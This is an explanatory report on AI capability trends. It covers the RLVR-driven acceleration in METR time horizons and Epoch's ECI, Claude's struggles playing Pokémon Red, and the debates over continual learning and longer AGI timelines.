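| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. The gap is about 18 points in Epoch's scores. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a much larger pretraining run, which lowered its loss, but its gain over GPT-4o was only about half of o3's.

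When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it observed that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, o3's horizon should have been three to four doublings longer than GPT-4o's. METR estimated GPT-4o's horizon at about 9 minutes, and estimates for o3 range from about 90 to 110 minutes, which is about three and a half doublings. The gain therefore extended beyond exam questions to software tasks lasting an hour or two.

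The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR. OpenAI had nearly a year between the two releases to improve its other training data, and o3 also uses far more computation on each question. Still, better text prediction can explain very little of the gain, and the studies of pretraining efficiency would have captured almost none of it.

### The break in the trend

The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to about four for models released from 2024 onwards. The first estimate of the faster rate depended on about six models, but METR reached a similar figure in early 2026 with more models and more long tasks.

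The ECI's growth rate also nearly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning training. At five points per doubling, 14 points a year is a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth measure, WeirdML, did not show such evidence, and a single straight line fitted its results best. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also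 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

The three positive results are not fully independent, because all of them lean towards programming and mathematics. They are good evidence that AI improved faster at the kind of task RLVR trains, but weaker evidence about the open-ended work that a broad definition of AGI includes.

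### How to test for a break

A line with a bend in it can always fit at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone proves nothing. With y as the ECI, or the logarithm of the time horizon, and t as the release date, the two candidates are:

y = a + bt

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

In the second, τ is the date of the break and c is the change in slope. One common way to choose between them is the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

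BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. The candidate with the lower value is preferred. Because the bent line has two extra parameters, it has to reduce the squared error by at least 31% to be preferred with 14 models, and by at least 45% with six. This test is still somewhat lenient, because searching through many possible break dates makes a good fit by chance more likely.

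The date of the break is less certain than its existence. One reanalysis of METR's record-setting models refitted the trend repeatedly, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data. A line with a break kept fitting better than a straight one, but half the estimated break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and some were as early as the start of 2023. Epoch AI had dated the change in METR's data to October 2024 and estimated an acceleration of only 40%, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months rather than four.

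o1-preview came out in September 2024, so it cannot explain a break in April 2024. Developers may have been using RLVR before they released models that reason at length. Some observers suspected this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time. Epoch AI's scores for models without reasoning training also offer some support. The best score among these models rose by only about 4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by nearly 8 in the eight months to GPT-4.5. However, each score is uncertain by several points, and GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run accounts for some of the later gain.

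Epoch's four-measure study used a test closer to forecasting. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to results from models released before a cutoff date, predicted the next six months of results, then added another model and repeated this. The smallest starting sets had only four or five data points. The researchers also dropped observations to check whether a single model determined which curve ranked first.

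For the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, so the evidence showed both a one-off gain and a faster trend. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A good six-month prediction is also weak evidence about whether the faster rate will last for years.

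### A faster trend or a catch-up

If RLVR started a lasting, faster trend, forecasters should project forward using the four-month doubling time. Starting from mid-2025 capabilities, AI could then complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2027, instead of the end of 2029 as the older seven-month rate implied.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the computing power behind AI, proposed a different explanation for the acceleration in 2025. Companies had begun RLVR with very little computation and could increase it rapidly while it remained a small part of their training budgets. Once RLVR used about as much computation as pretraining, it could grow only as fast as the whole budget. On this view, the acceleration came from RLVR catching up with pretraining. If it ended soon, time horizons would be less than a year ahead of their long-run trend and would then grow at the old pace.

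There is good evidence for the first part of this account. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1's additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. Reinforcement learning thus used only about 5% as much computation as the original training, and could grow twentyfold before matching it. OpenAI said it used ten times as much training computation for o3 as for o1. By July 2025, xAI reported using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4. Total training computation has grown three- to fourfold a year, so once reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining, its next tenfold increase would take about two years rather than a few months.

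The years before the break also fit Nesov's account fairly well. GPT-4's time horizon was about 5 minutes in March 2023. Fourteen months later, GPT-4o's was about 9 minutes, which is less than one doubling. Eleven months after that, o3 reached 90 to 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every five and a half to six months on average, only slightly faster than the long-run rate, so a slow year followed by a fast one could look like the start of a new trend.

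Nesov also expected growth in computing power to slow after 2026. If it did, performance that the old trend, brought forward a year, would predict for 2029 might not arrive until 2030 to 2032. To one forecaster, the acceleration suggested that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2027, but it was also compatible with a date several years later.

### What happened after o3

Nesov's estimate can be tested against how long the fast pace lasted. When horizons double every four months instead of every seven, they move a further 0.75 months ahead of the old trend each month. That lead stays below a year only if the fast pace lasts less than 16 months. It would have had to end by a date between about August 2025 and February 2026, depending on when in 2024 the acceleration began.

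The old rates, 6 ECI points a year and a seven-month doubling time, did not return immediately after o3's release in April 2025. The table compares what happened with what would have happened if they had.

| Measure | At o3's release | Expected at the old rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, June 2026 | 147.1 | 154 | 162.5 |
| Time horizon, November 2026 | 110 minutes | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

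The latest horizon is only approximate, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But the estimate would have to be more than three times too high for the true horizon to fit the old rate.

Not all of this later progress came from RLVR. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell slowly from 2022 until early 2026 and about seven times faster after that. Better base models may therefore explain much of the progress during 2026. The months between o3 and the end of 2025 better isolate the effect of RLVR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December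 2025, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Mowshowitz cautions that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens, which may have distorted the comparison.

By Epoch AI's figures, the ordinary version of OpenAI's best model gained about 9.5 ECI points a year between o3 and GPT-5.2. The "pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer, gained about 15 points a year between June and December. Both rates are well above 6 points a year, even though pretraining contributed little. The difference between the two rates suggests that part of the gain came from using more computation per answer, which users pay for with every question.

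Open-weight models provide a separate check. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using each model's release date and its base model's pretraining loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the overall rate for open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Improvements after pretraining therefore continued to matter well after R1. Because the calculation assumes a constant rate, it cannot show whether those improvements were slowing. Open models may also behave differently from the leading closed ones.

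Differences among companies also suggest that training methods were the cause. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the leading ECI scores by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once and then stayed about the same, while Anthropic's rose only in late 2025. A cause that affected the whole industry at once, such as better chips, should have sped companies up at closer to the same time.

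The evidence favours a faster trend that lasted at least until the end of 2025 over a catch-up of less than a year. By November 2026, after about two years at the faster pace, time horizons were about 18 months ahead of the old trend. Nesov's prediction depended on the acceleration stopping soon, so the fact that it continued does not refute the mechanism, and RLVR could still slow when companies can no longer expand it faster than their total computing power. The faster trend did not settle the argument about AGI. Many forecasters lengthened their timelines in late 2025 even though measured progress remained fast, largely because agents still could not learn on the job.

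## Spring 2025: Claude plays Pokémon and the argument over memory and planning

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model that could reason at length before answering. David Hershey, an engineer at the company, began streaming the model's attempts to play Pokémon Red, a 1990s Game Boy game. Claude often reasoned sensibly about its next move, yet it spent days lost in the same cave. Some viewers concluded that AGI was far off, while others thought agents needed only one more advance like the one that had just produced reasoning models.

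### How the experiment worked

In Pokémon Red, the player explores a map, catches creatures and trains them to fight. To reach the final battles, the player needs eight badges, each earned by beating a gym leader. The game takes many hours, but progress is easy to measure. In an interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), Hershey explains that the quality of ten hours of a model's work is hard to judge, whereas beating a gym leader is a clear result. Anthropic had not trained Claude to play the game, although the model had learned facts about it in pretraining.

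The technical account *Claude Plays Pokemon* describes a scaffold that, at each step, gave Claude its instructions, its notes, a summary of earlier play and the recent history. Claude reasoned about the situation, often for several paragraphs, and then used a tool to press buttons, edit its notes, or pick a point on the screen for the scaffold to walk the character to. The scaffold then returned a new screenshot and facts from the game's memory, such as the character's location and the health of its team.

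Claude needed notes because the history of its play soon outgrew its context window. It took 16,884 actions in about three days on the public stream. After every 30 actions, Claude summarised them and the scaffold deleted the full record, so only the summary and the notes remained. A second copy of Claude then checked the notes for contradictions and outdated entries and suggested corrections. Hershey kept the scaffold fairly simple because he wanted to learn what the model could do, not just to finish the game.

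### Progress and its cost

Claude 3.7 Sonnet played far better than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, went outside and wandered around, and the October version got its first Pokémon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges, which Anthropic credits to both longer reasoning and training as an agent. Hershey noticed that scores on some ordinary benchmarks had hardly changed between versions, but in Pokémon the difference was like "night and day".

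Julian Bradshaw, who followed the stream, gave a less flattering account that March in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*. Anthropic's three-badge run had taken about 35,000 actions. Bradshaw estimated that 10,000 actions took about 40 hours, so the whole run would have taken roughly 140 hours. Hershey's count of actions on the stream implies about 150. A website that collects players' completion times lists 26 hours for the entire game.

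The public runs went worse. Bradshaw describes the first as little more than a test. On the second, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels and a few opponents, and had two badges when the run ended after 35,000 actions. On the third, Claude spent about 69 hours in and around the same cave. Bradshaw's later posts, collected under *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, mention an abandoned public run that had three badges after more than 200,000 actions.

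A friend of Bradshaw's who watched much of the stream guessed that Claude would have got about ten times further with some human guidance once an hour. If so, Claude was competent for long stretches and needed help mainly when it had to notice that something was wrong.

### How the runs failed

False notes did the most lasting damage. Once the scaffold had cleared the history, Claude could not look up how it had reached a conclusion, so it tended to treat an old guess as fact. In one case, its notes placed the character outside a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, when it was outside an ordinary house. Claude corrected that mistake after it failed to get in, but others lasted much longer. According to a commenter on Bradshaw's post, one run ended after the notes had filled almost entirely with falsehoods about how far Claude had got and where it should go next, and Claude had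 become fixated on searching the southern wall of a single city. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Claude models and calls it a "memory corruption cascade".

On the third run, Claude knew that Route 4 led to the next city and wrongly inferred that it could get there without crossing Mt. Moon, a cave that separates the two parts of the route. Whenever it strayed into the cave, it deliberately let its whole team faint, because the game then returns the player to the last healing point, outside the entrance. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* presents this as one of Claude's more novel solutions. The tactic did get Claude out of the cave, but viewers who had followed the notes saw that it was sometimes close to the exit when it did this.

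Claude also deleted accurate notes. About 25 hours into Mt. Moon on the third run, it lost a battle, and the game moved its character back to a Pokémon Center. Claude concluded that it had already crossed the cave, so it erased its notes on the route. Better storage would not have prevented this, because deleting notes about a finished task is reasonable and Claude's mistake was thinking it had finished.

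Claude spent most of its time in loops. It kept trying to talk to opponents it had already beaten and pushed against solid walls in search of exits. The second run stalled because Claude never worked out that it had to speak to a character named Bill before it could continue. It kept returning to the same wrong ideas until Hershey gave up on the run. Writing down a failure did not reliably stop Claude from repeating it. One viewer saw it record that it had thoroughly checked a wall, then check the wall again the next time it passed. The viewer also noticed that Claude favoured places its notes mentioned often, the opposite of what exploring requires. Eventually the critic recognised the loop around Mt. Moon, and Claude went through the cave.

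Finally, Claude struggled to pursue two goals at once. Human players usually train their team by fighting as they explore. Claude could explore or train when that was its current goal, but when it tried to do both, it fought a little and then stopped training as soon as the team was moderately hurt. It was also bad at switching goals, such as from exploring to training when the team was too weak to go on.

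### Vision, memory or executive function

Bradshaw blamed poor memory and poor executive function (the ability to set and rank goals, notice failure and change course). But many of the failures could have started with poor vision. The best evidence for telling these causes apart comes from *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running Claude 3.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 on nearly the same scaffold.

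All three models could barely read the screen. In the bedroom where the game begins, they usually walked to the bed or a plant, identified it as the staircase, and spent another 50 to 70 actions finding the real stairs. They needed a coloured overlay to show where they could walk, and even then they sometimes tried to walk through squares marked as solid. A visual error can also lead to a bad plan. A model that mistakes a house for a Pokémon Center may record the mistake and base a plan on it, so a viewer who sees only the plan will blame the model's planning.

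*Research Notes* treats memory as a less serious problem than it first appears, because summaries and notes made up for most of it. The models still had little sense of how long anything had taken, so they did not realise that the solution to a puzzle that had taken them hundreds of actions was worth recording. Bradshaw's friend saw something similar on the stream. After the second run, Hershey gave Claude a better note-taking system, which improved its navigation but made its trouble with goals more obvious.

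OpenAI's o3 shows that better memory can do harm if a model doesn't discard its mistakes. It kept track of its context better than the other two models and produced some of the best play, once going straight to the stairs. But later in the same run it got the position of some Poké Balls wrong by two squares and held on to the mistake for hundreds of actions, although the screen plainly showed otherwise. Claude 3.7 had poor vision but was more likely to notice that its earlier statements were nonsense.

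Viewers disagreed about how weak Claude's executive function was. One commenter guessed that it might already be at human level, hidden by a visual memory worse than a six-year-old's. Another observed that Claude planned fairly well when it started from a clean context, and suggested separate contexts for battles, navigation and long-term planning. An experiment in *Research Notes* also points towards unused ability. Claude explored a maze noticeably better when told to use "depth-first search", a standard programming method of following each branch to its end before backing up. It still lost confidence just before it reached the exit. This fits Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling well, since a few words brought out a skill the model already had.

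Gemini's runs show how much the scaffold mattered. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro detailed text labels for the screen and a text map. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, states that the model finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours. Zhang kept improving the scaffold during that run. A second run, with a fixed scaffold and a newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours. Bradshaw put the second run at 36,801 actions, about as many as Claude had used to win three badges.

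Zhang attributed Gemini's lead to its better scaffold, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. *Research Notes* supports this, since its tests on a common scaffold found no clear advantage for Gemini. Gemini also had many of Claude's faults. When it got confused in one maze, Zhang told it to stay on the correct floor and solve the puzzle there, but it left the floor anyway. Action counts can be compared only roughly, because projects count actions differently. Still, a scaffold that made up for bad vision and poor mapping apparently made it possible to finish the game despite weak planning.

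In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and advertised its skill at keeping files of useful information, with a Pokémon navigation guide as the example. Hershey found that Opus 4 kept track of things much better, but at release it had won no more badges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stream may not have made good use of the new skill. Still, if memory had been the only serious obstacle, such a clear improvement should have got Claude further.

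Karten and colleagues later tested scaffolds more systematically on the early part of Pokémon Emerald. Models without a scaffold made effectively no progress. Models using general coding scaffolds such as Claude Code did better but lost track of how far they had got. With a scaffold that people had designed for the game, the same models finished the route, but that scaffold would not help them with a different task.

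### Whether the comparison with people was fair

Bradshaw wrote that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. Commenters objected to this comparison and to the 26-hour completion time, which comes from players who finished the game and reported their times to an enthusiast website. It leaves out everyone who gave up. Designers also test games repeatedly so that people will not get stuck, and rely on conventions that regular players know. Adults who rarely play video games can struggle even with introductory levels.

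Children get stuck in much the same way. One commenter, at about eight years old, could not get out of the first room, where the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to leave. Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed in the same house. Another child thought that losing a battle meant losing the game, and deleted the saved file. People usually get unstuck by asking someone or searching the internet, and Claude could do neither.

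Bradshaw replied that people are much better at getting unstuck. They try new things and learn from mistakes, and a six-year-old who played for as long as Claude did would get further. Claude had some advantages over the average beginner, since it knew a great deal about Pokémon and never stopped trying. The commenter who had raised the childhood example conceded that "worse than a 9-year-old" would have been a fair description.

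The objections weaken the exact ratio much more than the conclusion. Claude took over five times as long to win three of the eight badges as the listed time for a human to finish the game. Even if typical players needed 52 hours to finish, Claude would still have taken 2.7 times as long to get less than halfway.

Karten and colleagues later measured a human baseline, although in a different game and only up to the first gym leader. Average players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and an expert took 18 minutes. On the researchers' own scaffold, the fastest model took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the one on the stream, took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, or about 5 to 15 times as long as the average player. This game kept running while the models reasoned, so slow reasoning added to their times, as did bad decisions.

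### The argument over timelines

Bradshaw thought the stream showed that the previous six months of progress, though impressive, had fallen well short of the unhobbling Aschenbrenner had predicted. Bradshaw still considered AGI within two years possible, but thought it would probably require a new paradigm. Bradshaw's friend added that executive function is not an elite human skill, since a squirrel keeps track of its goals better than most language models do. It is hard to infer a timeline from this comparison, because if a squirrel's brain can manage goals, the mechanism may be fairly simple, but evolution also had a very long time to find it.

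One commenter called the failures convincing evidence that language models are far from AGI. The commenter also predicted that some company would eventually get a model through the game and that many people would then change their minds. The commenter thought this would be a mistake, because the success would depend on walkthroughs in the training data and on a scaffold built to keep the model on track.

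A second commenter disagreed and thought models were "one algorithmic improvement away from having executive function". Models had also been bad at deliberate reasoning until developers began using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A child who keeps losing eventually learns to step back and reconsider the goal, but Claude's training data contains little that would teach this. The commenter said they would not be surprised if researchers solved the problem within a year.

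A third person answered that the solution might come in a year, through one stunning insight, or take ten years or more. They said no available evidence could show which was more likely, and that AI research would probably keep alternating between long quiet periods and sudden jumps.

RLVR needs results that a program can check, and Pokémon offers clear signs of progress. Another commenter thought it would make excellent training material because Claude was bad at it but not hopeless. Others replied that a model trained on Pokémon would learn to play Pokémon, but not necessarily get better at managing goals in general. One possible answer was to generate an endless supply of games with obstacles, items and a chance to start again after failing. But a commenter pointed out that earlier attempts to train AI on computer-generated games had produced disappointing results. RLVR's success with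 mathematics was therefore only weak evidence that the same kind of training would work for executive function.

Bradshaw also acknowledged that AI companies might already have the answer. When *Situational Awareness* came out, Bradshaw had doubted that more thinking time would make much difference, because the essays did not explain how to make it useful, but at least OpenAI already knew how. A public demonstration shows what released models can do, so it may lag behind what researchers have found. The confidence of the leading companies suggested that they knew more, but this was weak evidence because companies also have commercial reasons to sound confident.

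### A calculation with missing advances

The disagreement becomes clearer with numbers. The following calculation is only an illustration, and none of the people in the exchange proposed it. Suppose that advances capable of closing part of the gap arrive at random, with an average of m years between them. The chance that at least one arrives within T years is:

P(one or more) = 1 − e^(−T/m)

If two separate advances are necessary, one arrival is not enough, and the chance becomes:

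P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−T/m) × (1 + T/m)

If advances come three years apart on average and the deadline is two years away, T/m is 2/3. The chance of closing the gap by then is about 49% if one advance is missing and about 14% if two are. The table shows the results for other assumptions.

| Average time between suitable advances | One missing | Two missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86% | 59% | 32% |
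| 3 years | 49% | 14% | 3% |
| 7 years | 25% | 3% | under 1% |

The seven-year row uses the historical rate for gains of at least tenfold, but advances that help an agent manage its goals could come more or less often.

Bradshaw and the commenter who saw models as one improvement away may have disagreed less than their wording suggests, since both descriptions fit a single missing advance. If such advances come once every three years on average, AGI-relevant executive function has about an even chance of arriving within two years, but only a 28% chance within one. The optimistic commenter would need to assume a faster rate to expect a solution within a year. Someone who sees the failures as proof that AGI is far off would need to assume that several advances are missing, that they come slowly, or both.

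The person who mentioned one year and ten years did not give odds. If an advance is as likely to arrive within one year as to take more than ten, the same formula gives an average wait of about five and a half years and a 30% chance that it arrives within two. Someone this unsure of the date can therefore take a two-year timeline seriously, but can't consistently expect it.

The forecast also depends on how many advances are missing. A forecaster who thinks one and two equally likely, and accepts the three-year rate, gets 32%. Moving from one missing advance to two raises the median wait from about 2.1 years to about 5.0, so two people who watch the same stream and agree about every failure can still have medians about three years apart.

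The formula leaves out the time developers need to turn a discovery into a working agent. A six-month delay would cut the 49% to 39%. It also leaves out growing research budgets and AI systems that help with research, either of which could make advances more frequent. Closing the gap in executive function would also not guarantee AGI, because other abilities might still be missing.

### Why the game could not settle the dispute

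Counting visible weaknesses does not show how many advances are missing. One advance in training could improve vision, note-taking and recovery from mistakes together, much as RLVR improved performance on mathematics, science and planning puzzles. But a single weakness, such as an inability to drop false beliefs, could take two discoveries to fix. Claude would probably have got stuck in Mt. Moon whether one advance was missing or two. If the failure was equally likely either way, it should not change the odds a forecaster gives to each. A few weeks of play at one level of technology also give no evidence of how often advances arrive.

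The failures are evidence that something was missing, but weaker evidence than they seem. Hershey told Engadget that "a small, tiny set of skills" might be enough for Claude to beat the game. He had seen coding agents become useful in this way, once the model behind them got slightly more reliable. If, again as an illustration, the game has 30 serious obstacles and an agent has a 10% chance of getting permanently stuck at each one, it will finish about 4% of the time. If steady improvement reduces that chance to 2%, it will finish about 55% of the time. Anyone watching would see repeated failure followed by success and might infer a breakthrough that never happened. The calculation with missing advances does not apply in that case, since ordinary progress would be enough.

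Early predictions about the game did little to settle the argument. One commenter expected a model to finish Pokémon Red within three months, which would force everyone who had lengthened their timelines to change them back. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue within that period, on 2 May, but Zhang had added help to the scaffold throughout the run, much as the sceptic had predicted, so both sides could cite the result. When Opus 4 then failed to get past three badges, one reader counted this in favour of longer timelines.

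A more informative test would have fixed the scaffold in advance, used several unfamiliar games and compared successive models. A sudden improvement across all the games after one change in training would have supported the idea of a single missing advance, while gradual gains would have suggested a threshold. Claude eventually finished Pokémon Red with a light scaffold. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes this largely to models gradually becoming smarter and better at managing their tasks.

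## June to December 2025: continual learning and the case for longer timelines

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, came to doubt short timelines through office work. In June, Patel (2025) argued that language models could not replace most employees because the models lacked continual learning, and that there was no obvious way to add it. Over the next six months, several prominent researchers made similar arguments but disagreed about how long a solution would take.

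### Patel's argument

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce the podcast by rewriting transcripts, choosing clips to post and co-writing essays. These were short tasks with text as input and output, and Patel rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might start no better, but Patel's editors had become very good by noticing small things, such as what the audience liked, while the models did not improve.

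Users can correct a model only by writing better instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next student, who has to play from the notes alone. Nobody would learn this way, however good the notes became. Models did adapt within a session. After Patel had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph became useful, but when the session ended it lost everything it had learned.

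Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. The Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had said on the podcast that, even without further progress, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each kind of task.

Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

| Milestone | Even odds by |
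|---|---|
| AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 2028 |
| AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human, in any white-collar work | 2032 |

Douglas and Bricken expected AI to handle taxes by the end of 2026. Patel thought it would take longer because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because there is far less recorded computer use to train on than there is text on the internet. His reasons for the 2032 date were less specific. He could not see how to add continual learning to existing models, but he considered seven years a long time in AI, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years earlier.

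Both dates are midpoints of very wide distributions. Patel thought AGI would probably arrive either by about 2030 or much later, because companies could not keep quadrupling their training computation every year beyond this decade. He also expected continual learning to make AI suddenly far more valuable, because copies of a model could work in different jobs and pool what they learned. His argument therefore implied that AGI was less likely in the next few years, but that there would be a larger jump when continual learning was solved.

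Two forecasters replied in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. He roughly agreed with Patel about the taxes but gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. He expected AI that could outperform human programmers to speed up research enough that an innovation otherwise due in 2032 would arrive in 2028.

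Ryan Greenblatt shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change, but denied that people learn in a fundamentally different way from AI models. Workers notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models needed many more examples and were worse at judging their own work, but both weaknesses were shrinking. Greenblatt also doubted that poor learning was usually what held agents back. In mid-2025 they could not match a human programmer who had three hours for a task. Few people learn much about a job in three hours, so those failures must have had another cause.

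### How context, notes and weights differ

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, developers freeze the weights when they release a model. A chatbot can seem to remember its user because it saves text in a database and can look it up later.

| Form of memory | What changes | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
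|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Only the text the model is reading | One session | Limited length, and a cost every time |
| Notes or database | Stored text | Until someone deletes it | Holds only what was written down |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Until someone removes it | Little room for new skills |
| Full weight update | The model's own weights | Until later training overwrites it | Can damage old skills |

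Long contexts take a lot of computation because a standard Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, which makes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion comparisons, and a text ten times as long needs about 500 billion, a hundred times as many. Total computation rises less steeply, since other parts of the calculation grow only in proportion to the length of the text. But the model has to use that text again in every session, whereas knowledge in the weights adds no computation to an answer.

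The largest context windows of 2025 held one to two million tokens (two million is about 25 novels). Longer sessions still depend on summaries, which can lose information, as in Pokémon. Patel found that Claude Code often undid improvements that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

Changing the weights avoids these problems but creates another. Suppose a developer trains a model only on new data. Each step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on that data. For small steps, the effect on an older skill is approximately:

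change in old error ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the size of the step, and g_old and g_new are the gradients, which point in the directions that increase each error fastest. Their product is positive if they point in similar directions, so the old skill improves along with the new one. If they point in opposing directions, the old error rises, and nothing in the new data corrects it. The model uses the same weights for every skill, so conflicts are hard to avoid. After many such steps, the model may lose the old skill almost entirely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

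Human brains seem to avoid it by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes gradually.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data with the new, or by leaving the original weights alone and training an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most popular version, a matrix of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model. Adapters are enough for small adjustments, but not for large changes in skill.

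Frozen weights also have advantages. If a chatbot learned from everyone who used it, some people would teach it to behave badly. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning. Companies might therefore hesitate to deploy continual learning even after they had a working method.

### Karpathy and Sutskever

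In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that agents would take about a decade to work properly. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that Karpathy's standard was demanding, since he meant an agent that an employer could treat like an employee or an intern. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that agents were not intelligent enough, could not use computers well and lacked continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

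Memory was only one of several reasons for Karpathy's forecast that AGI was a decade away. He called the problems tractable but difficult, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's page for the interview. His forecast also depended on his impression of the agents available that autumn, and he reversed his view of coding agents in December.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a more general diagnosis in November. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that AI had an age of research until about 2020 and an age of scaling until 2025, and now needed another age of research. He complained that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*), and that they could score almost perfectly on difficult tests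 and still be unreliable at unfamiliar work.

Sutskever hoped to build a system that learns well rather than one that already knows everything. Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, reports that he compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that would learn thousands of jobs by doing them and combine the results. Sutskever thought this was 5 to 20 years away. If he is right, developers cannot add learning on the job to existing models as a separate feature, because it depends on a better way of generalising from experience, which nobody had publicly demonstrated.

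### Ord's estimate of the cost of more reinforcement learning

Developers might not need continual learning if they could teach models every important skill before release. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued that doing this by expanding reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive. He estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

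The calculation starts with charts that OpenAI published for o1. The model's score on AIME mathematics problems rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computation per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when it received 100 times as much reinforcement learning. The second slope is roughly half the first, so a rise from 20% to 80% would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart that included o3 fitted this estimate reasonably well, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from 26% to 88%.

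Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the last. Two earlier studies suggested that using 1,000 times as much computation per answer has about the same effect. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, Ord squared that number:

100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× computation per answer ≈ 1,000,000× reinforcement learning

Ord estimated that, for the same amount of computation, a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from reinforcement learning as from predicting text, because each long attempt is graded only once.

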